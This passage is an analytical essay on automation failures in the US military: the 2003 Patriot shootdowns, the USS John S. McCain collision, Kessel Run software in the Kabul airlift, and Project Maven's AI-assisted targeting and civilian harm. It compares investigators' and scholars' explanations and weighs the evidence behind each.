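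The Defense Science Board similarly noted that about 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a death. It added that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war. The same software may therefore perform well against a barrage but be too dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying.

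### Army norms and Navy norms

Kahn and colleagues attribute the two shootdowns mainly to the Army's norms. They argue that Patriot's automatic default, the crews' training and the system's success in 1991 together biased crews towards trusting the machine, whereas Navy doctrine and training for Aegis favoured decisions by people.

The services also differed in who identified a track. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors shared the task. Kahn and colleagues don't say how many people did it in a Patriot unit, but Hawley found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both in the battery's control station and at the battalion. A reviewer who has rarely seen an ambiguous track is poorly prepared to question the software's answer.

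Army investigators criticised Patriot training for its rote drills, which left little room for judgement. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Navy's approach to training was different, though perhaps not by much. The Navy manual that warned of faulty IFF equipment described training as never-ending, but the same passage told sailors to train until their actions were almost second nature, which sounds much like drill.

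The manual placed responsibility on the sailors at the consoles. Patriot operators were nominally in control too, but the engineer Mary Cummings, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that they had ceded responsibility to the machine. A service's teaching about responsibility did not predict whom it blamed afterwards. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, whereas the formal investigation of the Vincennes shootdown, as *Machine Failing* notes, cleared the captain.

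The evidence for the contrast between the services is uneven. Kahn and colleagues draw much of their account of the Navy from that single manual, which dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, and much of their account of Patriot crews from people who were looking for faults after two shootdowns. Almost any service would seem more careful in its own textbook than in an accident inquiry. The two systems also had different purposes, and the Army had a good reason to prefer automatic engagement against ballistic missiles.

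Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. This could be true of the Tornado, since in the British account the crew launched the missile. It does not fit Hawley's account of the F/A-18, in which the batteries were in automatic mode. So an operator approved a false label, in the ordinary sense, in at most one of the two shootdowns.

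### What Hawley found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that they had stopped watching closely, did not take in what their displays showed and trusted the automation completely. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing specialists and observing Patriot training.

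Their explanation begins with the design. Hawley writes that engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, a pattern Bainbridge had described in industry two decades earlier. Designers and testers paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable crew and machine would be together. Over about 25 years, each upgrade added automation, and the operators gradually became supervisors of a machine. The Army did not change its training, procedures or staffing to match.

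Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and neither operator training nor standard procedures covered it. Users still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Crews measured their readiness by how well they performed routine drills, and the Army's evaluations encouraged this. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

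Hawley knew the system better than almost anyone outside the classified inquiries. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automated air defence, and a senior warrant officer on the 2003 investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. His work still has limits as evidence. Vane wanted an explanation of how the air-defence branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of them, and he already suspected too much trust in automation. In response, Hawley's team built a broad causal model but did not test it against rival explanations. We also can't learn much from his correct warning about how many batteries with the same habits never fired at a friendly aircraft.

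### Known faults and too little time

*Machine Failing*, which appeared a month before Kahn and colleagues' paper, draws on much of the same evidence but places the main cause earlier. In it, Ding argues against the high-reliability school. He doubts that better crews would have made much difference in 2003, because crews had very little time or information for overriding the system.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces Patriot's problems to a waterfall development process that had begun by 1985, when Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract to modernise the system's software. Hawley told him about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already spent the money. Scharre, whom Ding quotes, reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the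 error that killed the Tornado's crew.

Ding also relies on the Defense Science Board, which said IFF had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Ding describes the faulty technology as Raytheon's, but the board's summary does not mention Raytheon in its discussion of IFF. It criticises Mode 4, which needs both a transponder on the aircraft and equipment on the ground to work. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot's Mode 4 equipment worked and the aircraft's did not. Ding's case against the developers is therefore stronger on the classification criteria than on IFF.

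The chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft is *e* × *a*, where *e* is the chance that the software labels it a threat and *a* is the chance that the crew then fires. Kahn and colleagues focus mostly on *a*, which Army norms pushed close to 1, so the crew hardly reduced the risk. Ding focuses mostly on *e* and thinks that *a* could not have fallen far in any case. Crews could easily have lowered *a* by firing less often, but they would also have let more real missiles through. To avoid that, they needed a way to tell false labels from true ones in about a minute.

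The British inquiry suggests that better-informed crews could have avoided shooting down the Tornado. If they had known that a descending aircraft could meet the anti-radiation criteria, they would have had reason to watch the track a little longer, and the label would probably have changed. Someone could have told them what the tests had found without any new software. Ding is right that the developers should have dealt with the fault, but his claim that better crews could have done little seems too strong here. His claim is more convincing for the F/A-18, where the track itself was false and a ready launcher fired without waiting for anyone's judgement. Even then, a tactical director with better training on the automatic mode might have known what his order would do.

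### What the Army changed

The first change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get authorisation. The order therefore effectively took Patriot out of the war, but by luck no more Iraqi missiles came.

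The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair Mode 4, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and give operators more control over what a battery did, with new software, displays and training. In an unclassified extract that Hawley quotes, it recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley's team asked the Army to reconsider the operators' role and to develop more expert crews. The Army then developed a software release to address many of the faults the war had exposed, and the laboratory took part in its operational test. In Britain, the head of Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado.

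Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army now accepted that the system was not always right. It had added oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators how to query the system about a label. But training time had not grown substantially, and he thought it still fell short of what research on expertise suggested for such complex work. Official policy required "positive human control" of these weapons but did not clearly define it, and in his experience a "warm body" at the console could satisfy it. The Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

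## Ship steering on the McCain, 2017, and airlift planning in Kabul, 2021

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died in the collision and 48 were injured. As with Patriot, the Navy had automated work that people used to do by hand and had not changed the training to match, though here nobody had to decide whether to fire. In *Machine Failing*, Ding contrasts this accident with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the Air Force planned thousands of flights with software that developers had built in close contact with its users. He thinks that contact explains much of the difference.

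### A bridge designed for three people

A destroyer's helmsman steers from the bridge with a wheel that moves the rudders. The engines drive two propeller shafts, one to port (left) and one to starboard (right). The helmsman can control the shafts' speed or leave it to a sailor at a neighbouring console, the lee helm. On older bridges the throttles were physical levers.

In the early 2000s the Navy wanted to run its ships with fewer people. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the McCain's collision for ProPublica in 2019, report that a dozen or more sailors could crowd a destroyer's bridge. The new Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS) would let as few as three navigate the ship. Northrop Grumman won the first contract in 2008, the first destroyer sailed with the system in 2011, and the McCain received it in 2016.

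Sliders on a touch screen replaced the McCain's throttle levers, but the ship kept its steering wheel. *Machine Failing* describes the steering as touch-screen only, whereas Miller and colleagues describe the helmsman turning a wheel. The loss of the levers mattered more in the collision. A sailor can see and feel that two levers are in different positions, but can't feel the positions of sliders on a crowded screen.

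The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that the Navy had returned to larger bridge teams in 2013 without giving its engineers new guidance. The documents and training that came with the IBNS still assumed a small team. The McCain's equipment was therefore designed for a different division of work from the one its crew used.

The same investigators spoke to the Navy's leading human-factors engineers, who study how people use equipment. These engineers had not taken part in specific reviews of the new bridge systems. The Navy designed its combat information centres with much more discipline than its bridges, which different offices modernised piece by piece. Boeing took more care with a similar change, the introduction of electronic flight controls on its 777 airliner. It kept the conventional controls and made the aircraft's response feel the same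 to pilots.

### How crews adapted

Crews worked around the parts of the system they disliked. Most of the operators the US Navy's investigators interviewed controlled the throttles with the backup trackball and buttons because they considered the touch screen unusable. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that technicians even disabled the touch screen so that an accidental tap could not move the rudder. One component could not track more than 150 ships at a time, so the Navy told sailors to delete some before they reached the limit.

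Operators told the Navy's investigators that fault notices filled a crowded area of the display, were hard to interpret, and appeared so often that people came to treat them as normal. On the McCain, the system issued 63 alerts in August 2017. Most concerned the steering, and most were false alarms. The usual remedy was to restart the system. Few of the ship's technicians understood it, and the Navy had waived a requirement to carry a technician with specialised training because of staff shortages.

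The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, responded to the alarms by using the automation less. He often ordered the crew to steer in backup manual mode, which switched off the computer's assistance. According to Gizmodo, he told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, that other destroyer captains commonly did the same. Two captains he consulted in Japan agreed with him that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters.

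In normal mode, steering moved from one console to another only when the sailors at both had pressed a button to accept the change. In backup mode, any steering station could take control by itself. This was a sensible design because if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere in the ship would have to take over without waiting for an answer. But Miller and colleagues found that the danger was not clear to Sanchez. The Navy's manual lacked details on some procedures, and the ship's copy was three years out of date.

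The captain's distrust differed from ordinary algorithm aversion because the system had been unreliable for months. But he was mistaken about what he lost by switching the assistance off. He wanted simpler controls, and had no obvious way of learning that the simpler setting also made it easier for somebody to take the steering by accident.

Training was thin at every level. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the helmsmen had received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction himself. Before the installation, the Navy sent the ship an assessment of its training needs that left out the enlisted sailors who stand watch at the helm. Submarine crews about to receive new equipment got much clearer instructions, with a list of the qualifications that would lapse and a plan for regaining them. That difference is hard to blame on software, since the same navy prepared both kinds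 of crew.

### The collision

The McCain approached the strait before dawn with a tired crew. Sanchez's second in command and his navigator had recommended that the larger team used in restricted waters come on duty at 0500, but Sanchez postponed this until 0600, partly to let people sleep. Two months earlier another destroyer, the Fitzgerald, had collided with a merchant ship off Japan, and Sanchez had heard that some of its sailors had been working 100 hours a week. He had been on the bridge since 0115. At about 0435 the IBNS raised another false alarm, and within a minute he ordered backup mode.

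Shortly before 0520 a young sailor was at the helm so that the acting helmsman could eat. He had steered the ship by himself only six times before. Sanchez saw that he was struggling to hold both course and speed, and ordered the crew to split the job so that the helmsman would steer and the lee helmsman would control the propeller shafts. This was a sensible way to lighten the load, but the crew had not planned for it and had seldom practised it. The instructions on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations.

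During the change, somebody moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the petty officer supervising them all denied doing it. The NTSB's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, rule out a malfunction and point to a transfer started from the lee helm, probably by one sailor without the other's acceptance. Neither man noticed the name of the station in control, which both screens displayed in a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary print.

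The helmsman turned his wheel a little to test it, and the ship did not respond. At 0520:39 he called out a loss of steering. The McCain had needed some right rudder to hold its course. With the rudders now centred, it began to drift left.

Meanwhile the supervising petty officer was transferring control of the throttles to the lee helm through an on-screen menu, one shaft at a time. He had transferred the port shaft when the helmsman's call forced him to stop and announce the emergency over the ship's intercom. The starboard shaft stayed under the helm's control for more than a minute. The shafts were also no longer linked to change speed together, which sailors call ganging.

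Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down. The lee helmsman moved his slider, but only the port shaft slowed, first to the setting for 10 knots and then to the setting for 5. The starboard shaft stayed at the setting for 20, which pushed the ship to the left. The McCain turned more than 45 degrees in 79 seconds. Sanchez stared at an indicator showing that the rudders were centred and could not understand why his ship was turning.

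Sanchez and his second in command both concentrated on the steering. The many false steering alarms had already led Sanchez to choose backup mode, and now they made the wrong diagnosis, a steering failure, believable. Nobody on the bridge was checking what the lee helmsman's order had done to the engines.

The standard response to a loss of steering was to shift control to a station at the rear of the ship. That station and the helm on the bridge each had a red override button that took control for the station where it was pressed. Many of the McCain's sailors believed the button on the bridge sent control to the rear. At 0523:01 a sailor at the rear pressed his button and took control of the steering. Seconds later somebody on the bridge, trying to help, pressed the button there and took it back. The rear station regained control at 0523:27.

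The Naval Safety Command, which studies Navy accidents, adds that the rear console was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudders swung hard left when that station took control. The sailors there steered right, and the lee helm matched the two propeller shafts, but the tanker hit the destroyer's port side at 0523:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call. The steering machinery had worked throughout.

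According to PassageMaker, pressing the red button on the bridge at the start would have restored the steering and probably prevented the collision. The crew also failed to warn nearby ships by radio, so the tanker's captain could not have recognised the danger in time to avoid it.

### What the investigators blamed

The Navy's first public explanation focused on the people aboard. Its summary, which USNI News published as *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), attributed the accident primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". The Navy also acknowledged in the summary that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to operate the console in a steering emergency, so it is hard to see how they could have followed the procedure.

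The NTSB concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the bridge team's mistakes and the use of backup mode as contributing causes. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the operators' errors more likely, and that the bridge crew, especially the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued.

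Ding quotes the finding about the touch screen, which supports his argument. But the NTSB put oversight, training and procedures first, and its statement of probable cause does not mention the touch screen. According to the board, the design made mistakes easier, and the Navy had assigned people to use it who could not perform basic functions of their watch.

The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer who had received at most an hour's training also pleaded guilty to dereliction. The Navy removed several admirals from their posts, but Miller and colleagues found no consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the IBNS. A Navy spokesman told them the system had not played a major role.

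The Navy's instructions suggest that its engineers took the system's role in the collision more seriously. It sent every destroyer notices warning that sailors could transfer control by accident and that the instructions on many bridges did not explain transfers clearly. It also told captains to have one sailor steer and another control speed whenever they used the IBNS, the same division Sanchez had ordered. Later the Navy required captains to certify that their crews knew how to transfer control.

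### The return to physical throttles

After the collision the Navy surveyed its crews about the controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said the most common request was for throttles they could use, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). He put the touch screens in the category of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". Shipbuilders had a lot of freedom in designing bridges because no particular Navy specification covered them.

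In 2019 the Navy planned to fit the first physical throttles the following summer. Miller and colleagues reported a seven-year programme to install them and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and 32 existing ones. The Navy again chose Northrop Grumman for the work. Engineers also wanted each screen to show basic information such as heading in the same place, so that sailors moving between ships could find it easily.

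The survey led the Navy to restore the throttles, but *Machine Failing* overlooks it and finds no evidence that the redesign would draw on users' views. Ding has a better point if he means that asking crews once what they prefer is different from having them try each version as engineers develop it. Throttle levers would have made the mismatch between the shafts easier to notice, but they would not have prevented the lee helm from taking the steering. To prevent that, crews needed the normal mode, a more prominent indicator or a practised drill.

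### From a whiteboard to Kessel Run

The Air Force plans its flights in air operations centres. Part of the work is arranging aerial refuelling, in which a tanker aircraft passes fuel to another in flight. A planner has to match each tanker's fuel, place and time with the aircraft that need it, and one late take-off can disrupt several other refuellings. Planners once did this by hand on a whiteboard. Everybody in the room could see and change the plan, but they had to notice for themselves if a change left an aircraft without fuel.

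The Air Force had already tried to modernise the centres' software through a programme called AOC 10.2, for which Lockheed Martin won the initial contract in 2006. *Machine Failing* reports that a decade after officials set the requirements, developers still had limited contact with users. The Air Force replaced the programme with Kessel Run, its own software unit, whose developers worked with the planners. They built a version, let users try it, and changed it in response, instead of delivering a complete product at the end.

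The United States evacuated people through Kabul's airport in August 2021, when the Taliban took over Afghanistan, and the operation was a hard test for Kessel Run's software. Planners used one of its tools to set exact times for arrivals and departures. The operation took 2,627 flights over 17 days and flew out more than 120,000 people. For a time, it used half the Air Force's fleet of C-17s, which are large transport aircraft.

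The number of flights soon exceeded what the tool's designers had allowed for, and the tool began to fail intermittently while loading. The unit's engineers had it working properly within 12 hours. They added computing capacity and fitted more missions into a compact display. They tested their changes first on a separate copy of the system, while liaison officers told them what planners needed most urgently. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, told Ding that such a repair would have been impossible if users had first received the software in one big release.

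Beachkofski and the Air Force, through its press releases, supplied much of the evidence for this success, and both had an interest in a favorable account. *Machine Failing* treats the software as a single tool, although its notes cite releases about two programs, C2IMERA and SlapShot. The commanding general's praise for a "reliable, adaptable tool" comes from the C2IMERA release, while an engineer's account of the repair comes from the SlapShot release, so the general may have been praising a different program from the one that failed.

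### Does early contact with users explain the difference?

Ding's argument about the McCain is most convincing for the months before the collision. Technicians visited the ship in January 2017 because the IBNS kept crashing. They could not reproduce the error, but they told Sanchez that the potential for such failures was "inherent". In August he was heading for Singapore, where programmers were waiting to check the system. The Navy had also been slow to fix an earlier version of the integrated bridge. Eight of the first 12 ships to receive it reported losing throttle control intermittently during quick speed changes, and the Navy's investigators found that a fleet-wide fix took nine months. A team in daily contact with crews might have removed enough false alarms to keep Sanchez from giving up on the normal mode.

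Early contact with users would have helped less with the transfer of control. Sailors had good reason to want any station to be able to take over in an emergency, and experienced captains preferred the mode that allowed it. If the designers had only asked users what they wanted, they might have built the same feature. They would have been more likely to discover the problem by watching inexperienced sailors split the helm in a simulator.

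Ding cites Sanchez's choice as evidence against the high-reliability school, which values operators who can bypass a procedure to keep a system safe. Here the bypass made an accident more likely. But those scholars mean operators who understand the equipment, and nobody had taught Sanchez what backup mode removed. His case supports their emphasis on expertise at least as well as it supports Ding's criticism.

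Comparing Kessel Run with AOC 10.2 gives in some ways better evidence than comparing it with the McCain, because both programmes were meant to serve the same kind of work. But the two programmes differed in more than user involvement. An outside contractor ran AOC 10.2, at least initially, whereas Kessel Run belonged to the Air Force and could act without renegotiating a contract. Adding computing capacity in Kabul depended more on that freedom than on knowing what planners wanted, although the new display did depend on the planners.

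Kabul also fits the high-reliability explanation better than Ding allows. He argues that a chaotic 17-day operation left no time for the continuous learning that high-reliability organisations depend on. But the engineers listened to the people closest to the work, learned from a failure and corrected it within hours, and they had formed those habits before the evacuation began. Developing software this way may be one way to build a reliable organisation, in which case the two explanations overlap.

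Ding notes that the benefits appeared in one mission, not over years of operations. The Kabul airlift is good evidence that the unit could repair its software quickly, but its 2,627 flights are weak evidence that the software was unusually safe. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 coalition flights. If Kessel Run's software had caused accidents at that rate, there would still have been about an 88 per cent chance of seeing none in Kabul. The IBNS had also operated for years without a major incident before the McCain collision.

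The two cases also differed in the stakes and the time available. In Ding's example, an aircraft takes off without refuelling arranged and has to land somewhere that will not accept its passengers. That would have been serious, but planners could often have found the mistake before takeoff. On the McCain's bridge, a repair within 12 hours would have come too late. A ship's controls have to be understandable to the person using them at that moment, so designers need to find the worst problems before the ship sails.

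Ding does not discuss what an enemy might do to such a system. Public accounts give no sign that anyone tried to corrupt the planning software or feed it false data during the evacuation. In a war against a capable opponent, engineers would have to work out whether an outage came from heavy use or an attack, and a rushed update could give the attacker a way in. Ding accepts that continuous updating may be unsuitable for nuclear command and control, where the military has more reason to settle requirements and test thoroughly before anyone relies on the software.

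## Project Maven, 2017 to 2025: targeting with a smaller staff

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that uses artificial intelligence to help find and attack targets. Its developers worked beside the software's users, as Kessel Run's did, but their work led to air strikes and artillery fire instead of flight plans. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up the programme in April 2017. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it until late 2021.

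Cukor's complaint was about records. Early in the war in Afghanistan, he had worked with target names in Excel tables and links between people drawn in PowerPoint. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that in 2011 he helped bring in software from Palantir that combined such records, and that it showed at one point that American forces had raided a single location at least 20 times.

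Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose history of the project Kraus reviewed. The budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson interviewed hundreds of people and spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. Kraus admires the book but suggests readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes got a curated view.

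### From finding a target to approving a strike

A targeting cell has to find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any that are not lawful or valid, rank the rest and assign each to a unit that can hit it. Someone in the chain of command has to approve the strike, and analysts examine the damage afterward. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps came to use Maven for this work.

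| Step | Without Maven | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Analysts look through video and images | Software marks objects for analysts to review |
| Identify and locate | Analysts combine data from separate sources | Analysts see the sources together and choose which algorithms to run |
| Filter and rank | Staff and commanders | Staff and commanders, working from a shared display |
| Match a weapon and get permission | Staff pass requests along by hand | Software carries the request from one person to the next |
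| Check the damage | Analysts | Analysts, who can store their assessments in the same system |

Contractors trained image-recognition algorithms to mark people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, starting with thousands of hours of footage from Somalia. In December 2017 the Maven team sent the first algorithms to American special operations forces at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people.

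The analysts soon stopped using the first version of the software. It assessed each video frame separately, so a marker could appear in one frame and vanish in the next, and it marked everything it could. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and help adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

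Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays a lower figure from Manson's book. The first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. "Accuracy" here could mean the share of markers that were right or the share of real objects that the software found. Low accuracy in the first sense would leave analysts clearing false alarms, and in the second they would still have to watch the video themselves. The software was not yet reliable enough to trust, so the analysts who unplugged it were not showing algorithm aversion.

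Cukor had wanted Google to build the display for the Maven Smart System, but Google declined to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir's prototype was chosen. The system changed how information moved between people. It puts sensor data, images, friendly positions and proposed targets on one map, then passes a target from analyst to commander to firing unit. Previously, the Army staff who coordinate artillery could not easily get satellite images. Manson says much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence branch and deliver AI directly to operations staff.

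### The 18th Airborne Corps exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, began testing the system in 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said the corps at first wanted the software only to pick out possible targets from wide-area surveillance and pass them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). Each exercise started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

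Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to these exercises. Company engineers sat with the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. When the soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding recommends this kind of close contact with users. But the people near a target are not users, and they have nobody at the exercise to report what goes wrong for them. This limit mattered less for refuelling aircraft.

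Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She studied how the corps and the companies built the system, and the paper includes no test of its accuracy. She reports that General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by targeting efficiency. According to C4ISRNET, Cogbill said the corps could now complete a target pass in under a minute.

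### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven comes from Probasco's paper. She writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, she writes, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history, so matching it with so few people would be an enormous reduction in staff.

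But the paper does not define performance or cite a source for the comparison. Performance might mean the minutes between spotting a target and approving a strike, the number of targets identified in a day, or the share of those targets that turned out to be correct. A cell could be as fast as its predecessor but much less accurate. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* restates the claim as 20 soldiers handling the workload of 2,000 people, which goes further than Probasco did.

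The two headcounts may not cover the same people either. The 2003 figure seems to include staff who supported the cell, while the figure of 20 counts those in it. The smaller figure also leaves out the engineers who maintained the software. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the total near 70. The 2003 staff were also choosing targets in a war, among civilians and against an enemy trying to hide. The reduction in staff is probably real, but the public evidence doesn't support a ratio of one to a hundred.

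Probasco's study grew out of an agreement between her research centre, the corps and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The corps supplied data and access. The laboratory, whose staff contributed to the study, had worked with Cukor from 2018 on a display platform for Maven, according to Kraus. These ties don't make the claim false, but an outside check would be useful. Cogbill was less enthusiastic about the system than the comparison might suggest. He gave it a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

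Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute because it believed a missile was coming at it. A corps choosing its own targets often has no such deadline, so the pace is partly the Army's choice.

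### Where the work and the checks went

Probasco does not list which posts the corps could do without, but her description of the older process suggests that much of the staff reduction came from clerical work, such as collecting data from separate systems and passing requests along by hand. Software took over the first search of the images and the routing of requests.

Other work moved to companies. ECS Federal, a defence contractor, found the algorithm developers and brought them into the project or dropped them. MORSE ran continuous testing. Palantir engineers went with the corps on several deployments abroad. People outside the Army therefore hold some of the knowledge about when the software fails, and a small cell depends on being able to reach them.

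The clerical steps had some value as checks. Someone copying coordinates by hand can get them wrong, but can also notice that the position is in the middle of a town and ask about it. This was probably a weak safeguard, for the reason Bainbridge gave about operators' logs. A more serious loss is possible where intelligence staff once made their own assessment and operations staff then questioned it, because both may now start from the same marked image. An analyst who reviews only the images the software highlights may also see less of the surroundings, including signs of civilians nearby.

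Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 is the clearest public account of how far the change had gone. The people developing the system counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. Commanders still made the final decision to strike. She noted that American officials often promise a human in the loop, but the department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which she thinks implies something closer to supervision.

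Maven may also have added a check, because it tags every piece of data. People told Manson that this could improve accountability by letting headquarters follow what happened. Such a record would have helped the 2003 Patriot investigators. It can show that an officer approved a target after four seconds, but not what the officer considered in that time.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little sense of why the machine had flagged them. Kraus quotes the same phrase from an officer in the book.

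This is one person's testimony, and neither account gives the number of targets he rejected, the share of accepted targets that were wrong, or how closely anyone checked them later. But Probasco heard that operators in the same corps switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. Soldiers there evidently could distrust the software when they could see it fail.

Whether his quick acceptance was automation bias depends on how accurate the software was. By May 2022 the corps was using Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, which could then fire on them. On some days it sent 70, and on its busiest day 267. The corps has not published its error rate, but if, for illustration, the software was right 95 per cent of the time and the reviewers accepted everything, about 13 of the 267 points would have been wrong, as many as with no reviewers. A reviewer who caught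 half the errors would have cut that to six or seven, but would have needed some information beyond the marker on the screen.

### The strike at Barisha

A strike in Syria offers more direct evidence of how a correct detection can contribute to a wrong decision. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes what happened about 300 metres away to Barakat, a farm labourer whom two friends were driving home from work at an olive press.

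Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Barakat's friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated the attack, but never released the results.

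Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. If that account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody then had to decide whether the people in it were a threat. As on the Vincennes, people drew the wrong conclusion from accurate data. But without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, so Maven may well have been necessary to what happened.

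Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which seems too strong for a strike that a commander ordered. Public accounts don't include what the commander saw on screen, how the software had labelled the vehicle or how much time there was to decide. But they show that better detection can increase the number of judgements people have to make under pressure. A force that finds more vehicles needs more capacity to work out who is inside them, and this is the stage where Maven was supposed to save staff.

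### Civilian harm in Somalia

Shabibi's article, which Airwars and The Intercept published jointly on 18 November 2026, also compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. Airwars monitors civilian casualties and builds its Somalia records largely from local media and social media. Bot Mutiny, a news site, summarises the figures.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
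|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, while strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes, and about 19 to a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to about 31 in 153, but this is weak evidence of a real change, since chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four.

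Shabibi does not claim to have isolated Maven's effect on the increase in American strikes. He writes that other factors contributed, and that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. In early 2017, President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

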